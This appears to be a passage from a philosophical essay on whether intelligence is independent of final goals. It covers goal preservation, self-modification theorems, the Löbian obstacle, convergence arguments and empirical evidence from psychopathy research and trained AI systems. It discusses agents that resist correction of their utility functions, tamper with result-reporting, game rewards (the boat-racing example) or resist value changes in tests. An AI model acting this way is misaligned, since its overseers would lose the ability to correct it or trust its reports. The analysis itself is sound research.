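Häggström thinks people seem more flexible than a paperclip maximiser because, unlike the maximiser, they often don't know exactly what their final ends are. They try out different goals until one suits them. On his view, their greater willingness to revise their goals may come from this confusion rather than from greater intelligence.

Consider a doctor who isn't sure whether she ultimately wants to relieve suffering or to impress her father. She gives these credences of 0.7 and 0.3, and has to choose between two jobs:

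| Job | Value if she wants to relieve suffering | Value if she wants to impress her father | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural clinic | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Famous hospital | 4 | 10 | 5.8 |

She should choose the clinic. But if she could first find out what she really wants, perhaps by spending a year doing work her father never hears about, she could expect a value of 10. Finding out is therefore worth up to 3 to her. (This assumes that a 10 in one column matters as much as a 10 in the other. Utility scales have arbitrary units, so the theory doesn't guarantee it.)

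The year corrects her belief about what she wants, much as the sensor that looks at the sky corrects a belief, so the asymmetry still holds. If she ultimately wants to relieve suffering, she has no reason to spend the year in a way that would replace that end with the desire to impress her father.

But there may be no fact yet about what the doctor ultimately wants. Häggström says it is debatable whether humans have final goals. If the year makes her care about her patients, rather than revealing that she already did, she has no settled end for judging whether the change is a gain or a loss. Häggström's argument then gives her no reason to resist it. The argument works best for agents with definite final ends, and it is an open question whether an intelligent machine would have such ends or be more like the doctor.

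### Whether fully rational agents would want the same things

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith once defended a much stronger view of what reflection does, arguing that all fully rational agents would converge in their desires. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) explains that such an agent has no false beliefs, vividly imagines what the things it might want would be like, and has general desires that form a coherent and unified whole. Smith held that something is desirable only if all such agents would want it. He thought that otherwise people's reasons for action would depend arbitrarily on the desires they happened to start with.

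Smith's agents can converge even if their tastes differ. Smith prefers beer and you may prefer wine, but you can both agree that anyone who likes wine has a reason to go to a good wine bar. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, points out that this works for tastes but not for what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is happy to eat it if he ever comes to like it. In contrast, he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. For Smith's agents to converge, they would have to agree about which of their desires are ideals and share the same ideals. The saboteur might treat flooding the valley as an ideal, and want to do it even if he lost his taste for it.

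Smith's main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Sobel objects that people who came to agree usually shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing, and that much of their agreement depended on religious authority, bad reasoning or force. Even agreement reached through honest argument among humans would be weak evidence, because Smith needs convergence among all possible rational agents, whatever desires they started with. Sobel points out that killing everyone who disagrees with us would not make us right. He also finds it absurd that, on Smith's view, a person would have no reason to avoid pain if other rational agents failed to converge.

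*The Moral Problem* discusses Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no reason not to harm people outside his organisation. Because Smith's account requires all fully rational people to converge, it would imply that there are no moral facts if even one such criminal could be fully rational. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's answer to Harman is inadequate.

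Smith now says his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each examine the other's premises and find reasons to reject them. One ends up a utilitarian, who wants to produce the best overall results, and the other a contractualist, who thinks morality consists of principles that people could justify to one another. We could say which of them reasoned from bad premises only if we already knew what is desirable, which is what convergence was supposed to tell us.

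Smith has replaced the argument with one for a more limited convergence. He thinks we can rank agents by how good they are at being agents, much as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. An ideal agent does what it has most reason to do, and would still do so if its circumstances were somewhat different. But its own later desires could lead it to undo its earlier work, and other agents could get in its way. Smith says ideal agents are protected from both problems because they all want everyone to have the abilities to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and want not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities unless that person is interfering with others.

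If Smith is right, all ideal agents share two final ends, and the saboteur is not an ideal agent. But Smith says these desires are part of what makes an agent ideal, so they don't follow from being good at prediction and choice. The saboteur's protection would also come mostly from other agents not wanting to interfere with him. His own desire not to interfere with them wouldn't make it easier to blow up the dam. Smith leaves the argument that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one for another occasion.

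More recent work also casts doubt on whether reflection will lead agents to the same values. Moorhouse (2025), in *Convergence and compromise*, thinks it unlikely that most people will come to recognise what is good and be moved to pursue it, even with superintelligent advisers. If moral realism is true, the right view may be too alien to motivate people. If it is false, people who start from different values are unlikely to arrive at the same highly specific ones. This pessimism depends partly on Moorhouse's premise that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly ideal, since a wider range would require less agreement. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) similarly argues that nothing would guarantee that machines able to reason morally had the same values as us.

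Agents might also converge on several different ends. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the goal could stop almost anywhere. If every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey a single true morality, it could stop in only one place. But there might be a limited number of places where it could stop, with the starting point determining which one it reaches. According to Arbital, Christiano takes seriously the possibility that only some ends are stable under reflection in powerful agents with limited computing power, and that ends friendly to humans may not be among them.

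## Whether final ends survive self-modification

Reflection can change an agent's ends without the agent choosing to change them. Some agents can also change their ends on purpose, perhaps by joining a monastery or rewriting their own code. This matters to the independence claim because a machine that becomes far more intelligent may well do so by altering itself. If it can keep its ends through those alterations, a machine that starts out wanting paperclips could still want them when it is more intelligent than any human.

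### Why an agent would keep its ends

Yudkowsky's stock example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he knows he would kill people if he took it, and he doesn't want people to die. He would still refuse if the pill also removed any regrets.

Suppose someone offers the saboteur a similar change, replacing his desire for a flood with the engineer's desire to protect the dam. If he refuses, he will weaken the dam, which is worth 90 to him. If he accepts, he will reinforce it, which is worth −10 by his current values because he would be spending effort on preventing the flood. He would rate reinforcing the dam at 90 after the change, but he decides whether to accept using his current values.

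Häggström's argument about the paperclip maximiser has the same form, and it works for other ends too. If an agent has the utility function U and considers switching to V, then by its present standard the switch is worth

EU(switch to V) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o given that its successor pursues V) × U(o)

A successor that pursued U with the same skill and options would do at least as well under U as one that pursued V, since it would choose whatever scored highest under U. So the agent gains nothing by switching to V, and it loses something if V would lead to acts that rank lower under U. This is the reason for goal preservation, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, and it applies only to final ends.

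Bostrom thinks an agent's reason to preserve its final ends is in a sense more basic than its reason to survive. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to avoid losing one copy if the others have the same ends. By the same logic, if the saboteur cares only about the flood, he would rather die and leave the job to an equally capable accomplice than survive but come to want to protect dams.

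The definition of instrumental rationality alone doesn't imply any of this. The saboteur's end has to concern what happens after the change, since someone who wanted only to enjoy this afternoon would have no reason to mind what he wanted tomorrow. The saboteur also has to foresee what his successor would do and judge it by the ends he has now. And the change must not bring him another advantage that outweighs the loss.

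### Three ways of valuing the future

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would have a drive to preserve its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns his argument into theorems. In one version of the paper's model, the agent takes an action at each step and also picks the utility function it will have at the next. It can make any change at any time, which exaggerates what real agents can do. Whether it chooses to make a change depends on how it values the future.

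What they call a hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts its future acts as if changing itself would make no difference to them. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts that a changed successor will act differently. Here is how each kind of saboteur would rate three options after a positive reading on the gauge, assuming that if he valued every outcome equally he would just stay at home:

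| Option | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep wanting the flood | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Come to want the dam to stand | 90 | 90 | −10 |
| Come to value every outcome at 100 | 100 | 90 | 42.9 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that assigns every outcome the highest score. They imagine a chess program that uses a bug in its text interface to set its utility to 1 whatever happens. The program then no longer tries to win at chess, and may try only to stop anyone from changing its utility function back.

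The ignorant saboteur sees no difference between the options, so an agent like him might accept any of them for a free lunch and ruin itself by accident.

A realistic agent makes only changes that are harmless by its original utility function, such as rewriting itself to run faster. Suppose it considers a successor that would choose worse, by that standard, after some possible observation. The model gives every observation some chance of occurring, so adopting this successor would give the agent lower expected utility than staying as it is. Any successor it adopts must therefore choose as well as the original would have. The same argument then applies to the successor's successor.

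*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an earlier proof of a similar conclusion, which assumed that an agent modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues object that the proof shows only that one of the agent's best policies leaves its utility function unchanged, which is true even of ignorant agents.

These theorems show which agents will keep their ends, but not that rational agents must value the future realistically. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the utility function it started with, so they count the chess program as a failure, even though it does perfectly by its current utility function. They acknowledge that it is nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by the original function, since that is what these agents maximise.

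Realistic agents can also cause problems for their designers. An agent given the wrong utility function will resist correction. If its designers want it to learn its values gradually, it will prefer to keep its current ones. A realistic chess program whose goal is high scores might leave its utility function alone but tamper with the program that reports the results.

### Agents that make small mistakes

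The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they always choose the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if they only come close. The agent in their model gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and multiplies it by a discount factor γ for every step it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, the most it can ever look forward to is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Suppose its initial choice, which includes choosing a successor, may fall short of the best one by up to ε. Then what it can expect to lose from step t onwards, compared with the best it could do from there, may be as much as

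ε ÷ γ^(t−1)

until this reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the agent may lose a thousandth of the maximum at the first step, about a hundredth by step 23, a tenth by step 45 and everything by step 67.

This happens because the agent barely cares about step 67 when it makes its first choice. Losing all 10 units at step 67 counts for less than 0.01 at that first choice, so an agent that allows itself errors of 0.01 may adopt a successor that will be useless by then. If the agent couldn't modify itself, and always chose within 0.01 of the best option, it would never fall more than 0.01 short of the best possible result from any step onwards.

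Other imperfections don't grow like this. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that choose perfectly but are slightly wrong about the world, about the right utility function or about how much to discount the future. The ability to self-modify doesn't make the worst case worse for any of these agents. For example, if the utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, the agent can lose up to 0.2 of the 10 units, however long it runs. It sees nothing wrong with its slightly mistaken ends, so it doesn't replace them with worse ones.

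Tětek and colleagues calculate worst cases, so a careless agent might do better than this. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent. By its own discounted standard the agent loses only 0.01, so the loss is minor if it really cares so little about the distant future. The result is more worrying if the agent discounts the future only to make its calculations manageable. An agent that tried to protect itself by taking its own carelessness into account might be just as careless in doing so.

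### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

A very cautious agent might refuse to change itself unless it could prove that the change was good by its present ends. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its present utility function.

Suppose the saboteur is a machine of this kind. He has designed a faster successor with the same ends, which will set off explosives only if it can prove that doing so will flood the valley. He wants to conclude that any explosives it sets off will flood the valley, because it will have proved that they will. This inference assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same axioms as he does, he would have to prove from those axioms that everything they prove is true.

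The saboteur can't prove that every statement provable from his axioms is true. If he could, he could prove that if "0 = 1" is provable, it is true, and so prove that his axioms never lead to that contradiction. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent set of axioms that a computer could use and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem adds that such axioms can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that they already prove. So the saboteur can't approve all of his successor's proofs in advance. He could check each one as it came in, but that would defeat the purpose of building something faster.

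Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper. The saboteur could get around it by giving the successor weaker axioms, which he can prove reliable. But the successor would then have to give its own successor even weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the last. Refusing to build a successor doesn't solve the problem either, because the saboteur also has to decide whether to trust the proofs he will find tomorrow.

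None of this gives him a reason to want something else, but it does mean that an agent may want to pass on its ends and be unable to prove that it has done so safely. The problem is much less serious for agents that don't insist on proof. The engineer can trust the judgement she will have next week because it has usually been good in the past. The agents in Everitt and colleagues' model don't have the problem at all, because the model gives them a correct prediction of what each successor would do.

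### When it pays to change

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may change its own final ends. Other agents may be able to see its ends, and would treat it better if it had different ones. They may also have preferences about its ends, which it could have reason to satisfy or frustrate. It may have an end about its own ends, such as becoming compassionate. Finally, an end may take up memory that would be more useful for something else. If the saboteur also had elaborate preferences about dams on Mars, he could forget them to free up memory, since he will almost certainly never act on them.

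In a footnote, Bostrom suggests a further reason why an agent that follows evidential decision theory might change its final ends. It might adopt altruistic ends because doing so would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere were doing the same. But he notes that it could get the same result by acting altruistically each time, without changing its ends.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, examine the case where others can see what an agent wants. They think an agent will usually change its utility function only if the change is good by the old one, the agent cares how others will treat it, and those others can at least partly observe the change.

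In one of their examples, an AI promises to reward a woman called Alice if she helps it. Suppose that her help is worth 10 paperclips to the AI and rewarding her means giving up 4. Once she has helped, the AI has nothing to gain from rewarding her. She can see this, so she doesn't help, and the AI gets nothing. But suppose the AI first changes its utility function so that breaking its word is as bad as losing 5 paperclips, and lets her check the change. Now it will reward her, so she will help, and it will end up with 6 more paperclips. The AI stops caring only about paperclips because doing so will produce more of them.

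A good reputation could sometimes have the same effect. But Miller and colleagues argue that an agent that can rewrite itself has less to lose by cheating, because it can always win people back by rewriting itself later. Others will therefore rely less on its reputation.

Making itself incapable of lying isn't always wise for an AI, though. Suppose the AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will go away, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who can't tell will only raid the fields. If everyone knows the AI can't lie, it will tell attackers when the castle is strong, so its silence will reveal that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 10 in a raid and 100 when the castle is destroyed, the honest AI loses 50 on average, while an AI known to be capable of lying loses only 10.

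Stranger changes to an agent's final ends might also serve its original ones. A paperclip maximiser could publicly modify itself to hate green paperclips, so that its future enemies would make lots of them to spite it.

A series of such changes can leave an agent with ends very different from its original ones. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. To seal it, both agree to care equally about paperclips and thumbtacks, since each expects this to produce more of what it originally wanted. They then meet a powerful AI that likes thumbtacks but hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its ends. Suppose that war would leave them with 50 of each item, and surrender would produce 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips. If they value each item at half a unit, they rate war at 50 and surrender at 100, so they surrender. The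 former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although each change it made was reasonable given the ends it had at the time.

When it first changed itself to take an interest in thumbtacks, it could have avoided this by also giving itself a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original utility function.

The most extreme case is a world where many AIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive. The slightest disadvantage is fatal, and they can't agree to restrain themselves. Every day they meet in pairs, and those whose utility functions give more weight to treating partners well get more resources. An AI that keeps more of its original end than its rivals will die, so the survivors give their original ends almost no weight. Miller and colleagues think the survivors might all converge on nearly the same utility function.

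This would be a counterexample to what Miller and colleagues call the strong orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any end *in any environment*. (Arbital uses "strong" to mean something else.) But Miller and colleagues accept that more or less every combination is possible in some environment. They also say that an AI much more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its ends for the sake of others.

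So their examples count against goal preservation more than against the independence claim. In the competitive world, rivals stop an agent from keeping its original end. Extra intelligence helps the agent see that it has to adapt, but wouldn't make it give up paperclips if it had no rivals. The survivors would share an end that helps them survive, and nothing in the argument suggests that this end would be good.

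### Dropping the end instead of taking the means

So far, an agent that gives up an end for no benefit seems to have made a mistake. That is less clear if instrumental rationality only requires coherence. On the wide-scope reading of this requirement, you can meet it either by taking the means or by dropping the end, so the ruler who doesn't want to kill his rival can resign instead.

Philosophers have a good reason to read the requirement this way. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) warns that if intending an end gave you a reason to take the means, you could create reasons at will. The saboteur could give himself a reason to buy explosives just by deciding to flood the valley. The wide-scope reading avoids this, but it also gives him no reason to keep his end.

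Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require goal preservation. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Bostrom's argument is about means-rationality. But an agent that abandons an end doesn't fail to take a required means to any end it has, because the abandoned end is no longer its own.

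One of their characters, Ronya, has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Refusing it would be a failure if she still had the goal, but she doesn't.

In the comments on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the forum post in which Southan announced the paper, a critic gives a different case. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button today. The critic says she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping her goal is a necessary means to getting one.

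Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They write that "means-rationality does not prohibit setting oneself up to fail" at a goal that one will have given up by the time of the failure. The critic answers that someone is irrational if she doesn't take the necessary means, whether or not she has failed yet. This seems right in ordinary cases. Someone who has to catch an early train and doesn't bother to set an alarm is already being irrational the night before. Southan and colleagues agree about ordinary means, but they make an exception when the means to a goal is having that goal.

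Whether the exception is justified depends on what having an end means. Southan defines a goal as something an agent intends to bring about, and people often abandon intentions without being irrational. Another commenter objects that a goal separated from desire is hardly a goal. On the definition used here, the saboteur's utility function ranks everything he could do, including giving up his end. If he gives it up and gets nothing in return, he chooses an option worth −10 to him over one worth 90, and he makes that mistake while he still wants the flood.

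Southan suggests in the comments that an agent could judge the future by its current goal and still regard failure as irrelevant in a future where it no longer has that goal. This is true of some ends. For example, you might want to finish a novel only if you keep enjoying it, so you lose nothing if you stop enjoying it. But Gandhi wants to avoid murder even in a future where he no longer objects to it. If the saboteur likewise wants the valley to flood whatever he later thinks, Southan's suggestion replaces his end with a different one.

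Some commenters suspect that the paper is about short-sighted agents. A paperclip maximiser that cares only about what its next action produces will be indifferent between two actions that each make ten paperclips, even if one also makes it want cakes from then on. Others compare the paper's agents to the hedonistic agents of Everitt and colleagues. Southan rejects both readings and says the paper claims only that it wouldn't be instrumentally irrational for agents to change their goals, not that they will. He also grants that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

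Much of Bostrom's argument survives that concession, since he wanted to predict what agents would probably do. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* considers agents whose desires are chosen at random and finds that instrumental rationality still biases them towards preserving those desires. This bias is weaker than a requirement, but it may be enough to support a prediction. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom also needs an account of what promoting a goal means. If it means making the goal more likely to be achieved, the saboteur normally promotes the flood by continuing to want it.

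### Weighing past and future values

People sometimes choose to change their values without the kind of reason Miller and colleagues describe. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. He suggests that she may already want to become a person who cares about someone in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which involves this change in values. If so, she still makes the decision based on her present ends.

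In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person whose values change over time should rank her options by a weighted average of her past, present and future utilities. A woman deciding whether to have a child can then count the love she would feel for the child as a reason to have it, even if she doesn't yet want to feel that love.

This makes no difference to the saboteur if he can easily get his flood. Keeping his end is worth 90 by his present values and by the values he would have later, whereas switching is worth −10 by his present values and 90 by his new ones. Unless his future values get all the weight, he should refuse. But suppose that guards now prevent him from weakening the dam, though they would be delighted if he reinforced it. If he keeps his end, the best he can do is leave the dam alone and hope, which is worth 42.9. If his future values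 get a weight f and his present values the rest, switching is worth

(1 − f) × (−10) + f × 90 = 100f − 10

This is more than 42.9 if f is above about 0.53. The calculation assumes that his old and new utilities are on the same scale, which is as hard to justify here as it was for the doctor who didn't know what she wanted.

His past values would still count after the change. If he now wanted to protect the dam but gave his old desire for a flood a weight of 0.4, reinforcing the dam would be worth 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 10 = 50 and leaving it alone about 51.4, so he would go home.

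Pettigrew's proposal conflicts with goal preservation because it rejects the assumption that an agent should rate its options only by its present ends. The bare definition of instrumental rationality, on which an agent should serve its own ends, leaves open whether those include its past and future ends. Anyone who wants to derive goal preservation from the definition has to add that only present ends count. This is a natural assumption, and it is built into the standard formula for expected utility, which uses the agent's current utility function.

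Giving weight to future values doesn't favour good ends over bad ones either. Suppose the engineer had no materials for reinforcing the dam but plenty of explosives. If she kept her present values, she would leave the dam alone, which is worth 57.1 to her. If she gave her future values a weight above about 0.67, she should become a saboteur.

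## What people and trained AI systems show

The independence claim is about which agents are possible, so a correlation between competence and values would not refute it. Even if every good engineer alive wanted dams to stand, there could still be a good engineer who wanted them to fall. The correlation would still matter to people living below a dam, because it affects how likely they are to meet a skilled saboteur. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that writers on AI tend to slide from the claim about possibility to a much stronger one, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. Decision theory can't settle the stronger claim, which depends on how minds actually become competent.

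### Railton on learning about facts and learning about people

Railton (2020) suggests in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may have a "root connection". If they do, we couldn't remove an artificial system's moral sensitivity without seriously damaging the rest of its intelligence.

He starts with babies. A baby can do little for herself, and nothing around her matters more to her than people, so to predict what will happen next she has to work out what they are trying to do. Babies can tell people's goals from their behaviour by about nine months. Later they grasp that other people's desires and beliefs may differ from their own.

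A baby also has to trust before she has any grounds for it. She can't check her eyesight without relying on it, or learn which people are reliable without first relying on someone. Railton thinks this readiness to trust goes with a readiness to cooperate. In their second year, children will try, without encouragement or reward, to help a stranger finish a task he is failing at. At three or four, children in a range of cultures resist rules from people in authority if they think the rules are unfair or do too much harm.

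Much of this is about understanding other people, which a con artist also has to be good at. The saboteur needs to know what the guards can see and what they expect. He can predict, without caring, that a guard will lose his job over the flood. Railton says that a morally sensitive system would have to give other people's goals weight for their own sake when it decides what to do, and predicting people well doesn't seem to require that. Nor does being good at moral reasoning, as Dung's uncaring professor of ethics illustrates. Dung reads Railton as saying that intelligence and moral abilities develop together by default, and points out that Railton doesn't claim every possible superintelligence would be moral.

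Railton has a better argument about communities. He accepts that people with Machiavellian personalities can be quite intelligent and do well by taking advantage of others, but exploiting a community that shares knowledge is easier than building one. For example, self-driving cars that pooled their driving data would learn to drive safely much sooner than cars that each used their own data to gain an advantage over the rest.

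This is a good reason to expect a society of rival saboteurs to be bad at science. But a single saboteur can still learn hydraulics from a textbook that honest people wrote. Agents also don't have to be moral to share data if they all have the same final goal. A million copies of a paperclip maximiser, for example, could trust each other completely.

### Whether psychopaths are less intelligent

Railton also appeals to psychopathy, a cluster of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, manipulativeness and impulsiveness. According to Railton, research shows that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves and others, unlike the cold geniuses often portrayed in films. If moral learning and other learning depended heavily on each other, we would expect people with strong psychopathic traits to be clearly less intelligent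 than average.

More intelligent people score very slightly lower on psychopathy, on average. In *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) combined many studies and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and overall psychopathy. An earlier version of the paper gave the same figure, based on 105 correlations and 27,094 people. If both traits follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two people picked at random will be the less psychopathic one about 52 percent of the time.

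The results varied by trait and diagnosis. The interpersonal traits of psychopathy, such as superficial charm and manipulation, were associated with higher intelligence. Its affective traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse, were associated with lower intelligence, as Railton would predict. Intelligence correlated at −0.13 with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based more on behaviour, and at −0.11 with conduct disorder, but the correlation with oppositional defiant disorder was slightly positive, at 0.06.

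*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a later meta-analysis, objects that the earlier one combined studies that defined psychopaths and non-psychopaths in very different ways. It used stricter rules and covered 143 studies, with 192 results for psychopathy and 15 each for narcissism and Machiavellianism. None of the three had a meaningful relationship with intelligence. Factor 2 psychopathy, which covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour, had a small negative correlation with it. So the link with low intelligence may have more to do with acting rashly and breaking the law than with not caring about other people, although the earlier analysis found a negative correlation for callousness, which counts against this.

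In both analyses, results varied widely between studies. Many of the studies sampled prisoners, which leaves out psychopaths clever enough to avoid prison. Psychopathy is also a matter of degree, so a high score doesn't mean someone has no moral concern. Still, a strong connection of the kind Railton suggests should show up in samples this large, and the data are consistent with a weak one at most, at least for the abilities that intelligence tests measure.

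### What intelligence tests leave out

Those abilities are not the same as instrumental rationality. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has spent much of his career showing that intelligent people can be bad at weighing evidence and making decisions. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Stanovich, West and Toplak describe an experiment in which American students read about a car that was eight times as likely as an ordinary family car to kill the people in the other vehicle in a crash. About 78 percent of the students thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about 51 percent thought Germany should ban it when it was a Ford. The more intelligent students were just as biased as the others.

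Intelligence predicts how well people do on many other reasoning tasks, including problems in logic and probability. But if it doesn't predict whether people judge evidence fairly when their own side is involved, the results on psychopathy are only an indirect test of Railton's idea. A better test would measure how well people with psychopathic traits make decisions.

*Psychopathy and Decision-Making* tested about 60 offenders with the Game of Dice Task. In the standard version, the player bets on repeated dice throws. A bet on a single number wins or loses $1,000 and loses $667 on average. A bet on a group of four numbers wins or loses $100 and gains $33 on average. Players score well if they mostly choose the safer bets.

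Offenders with a more antisocial history and lifestyle made worse choices (a correlation of −0.35). Callousness and egocentricity were weakly correlated with better choices (0.18 and 0.13), but in a sample of this size we can't easily distinguish a correlation from chance unless it is about 0.25 or larger. We therefore can't conclude that callous offenders chose better, though there is no sign that they chose worse. Scores on a short intelligence test barely predicted choices (0.05), much as Stanovich might expect. This is one small study of one simple game, but its results fit the independence claim better than a root connection.

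Evidence from humans is of limited use here, since people all have similar brains and nearly all grow up being looked after by other people. As Dung says, intelligence and ends might be linked in humans but not in machines.

### Training a machine on almost any reward

Dung thinks that undermining the orthogonality thesis requires showing that an agent can't learn certain abilities without having certain final ends. He finds some evidence against such a link in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The programmer chooses the reward separately from the learning method, and the same method can make a program very good at earning almost any reward.

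A program can learn to pursue even a silly reward very well. Programs that learn video games often find ways to collect points without playing as the designers intended. In a boat-racing game, one program learned to get what its programmers had rewarded by circling and hitting the same targets again and again, and it never finished the race.

One of several limits to this argument that Dung mentions is that rewards must not be too rare. Suppose a program gets a reward only if it makes the right choice between two options twenty times in a row. If it starts by choosing at random, it will succeed about once in a million attempts, and until then it has nothing to learn from. An agent could want such an outcome, but it would be hard to train one from scratch by rewarding only that outcome.

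A more serious limit is that most of these programs learn only one game. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the broad competence that a superintelligence would need. A program rewarded for making paperclips in a room with a paperclip machine might learn to pull a lever and then stop improving. To make it learn physics and economics, its trainers would have to put it in an environment where those subjects helped it make paperclips. That restricts where the program learns, but it might not restrict what the program is rewarded for.

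It is also unclear whether a program trained on a reward has that reward as its goal. In Dung's thin sense, having a goal is just behaving in a certain pattern. But natural selection in effect rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, and people use contraception. A trained machine might likewise acquire a goal that was merely correlated with reward during training. This makes it harder to tell which goals reinforcement learning produces, but gives no reason to expect good ones. Systems that learn in other ways are even harder to interpret, and some philosophers deny that a system trained only to imitate examples can have goals at all.

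### Whether an agent needs values to know what is relevant

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get most of their knowledge by learning to predict the next word in huge amounts of human writing. Developers then train them further, partly by rewarding answers that people like. Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models, because they learned human values and knowledge together.

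He thinks that living things can't separate the two either. Animals evolved to notice what mattered to their survival. A bitter taste is both unpleasant and a prediction that the food may be poisonous. Eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and largely ignore the background.

Heylighen also argues that every intelligent agent needs such guidance. If a chess player has 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, more than there are particles in the universe. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways of writing a 500-word answer with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. No agent could examine all these possibilities, so it has to consider only the relevant ones, and Heylighen thinks it uses its values to identify them. He argues that an agent that judged everything by the number of paperclips would lose this guidance and be overwhelmed. It couldn't even list everything that might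 get in its way, such as rust, termites and sunspots.

Chess itself provides a counterexample. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, and its only reward was the result of each game. It examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as the leading conventional program and still beat it, because it had learned which moves were worth examining. So an agent with a single, simple end can learn what is relevant to that end. Chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and nobody has trained an equally single-minded program to deal with the real world. But Heylighen argued that the number of possibilities makes this impossible, and AlphaZero coped with the number he gives for chess.

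His point about language models is more convincing. A system that learns from human writing will probably pick up human ideas about what is acceptable. Heylighen says there is zero chance that such a model, if asked to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible, would propose human flesh as a raw material. But people also write about murderers and fraudsters. To predict what a poisoner in a novel will say next, a model has to learn something about what poisoners want. It may therefore learn many sets of values, good and bad, and a little further training might affect which of them guides its answers.

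### What larger models prefer

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models have coherent preferences. The researchers described hundreds of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or a change in the law, and had each model choose between many pairs of them. They then looked for a utility function that would predict that model's choices.

A utility function fitted the answers of more capable models better. A system that answered at random about three outcomes would have circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) a quarter of the time. The most capable models had them in less than 1 percent of cases. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires.

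So more competent models seem to have more coherent preferences, at least among models from around the beginning of 2025. This doesn't count against the independence claim, because the saboteur's ranking is as coherent as the engineer's. Some models also valued human lives differently depending on which country people lived in, which their developers are unlikely to have wanted.

They also found that the preferences of different models became more alike as the models became more capable, which is harder to square with the view that intelligence is independent of values. If the two were unconnected, we might expect capable models to disagree as much as simple ones. But these models had learned from much the same writing, and their developers had given them similar training afterwards. Their preferences could have converged because the more capable models learned this shared material better.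 Testing whether intelligence itself made the models agree would require comparing capable models that had learned from very different material.

The experiment also relied on forced choices between short descriptions, and a model that could act might not pursue what it picked in a questionnaire. In tests, some models, but not all, have resisted attempts to change their values, which is some evidence about how firmly models hold them.

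### When a narrow lesson changes wider values

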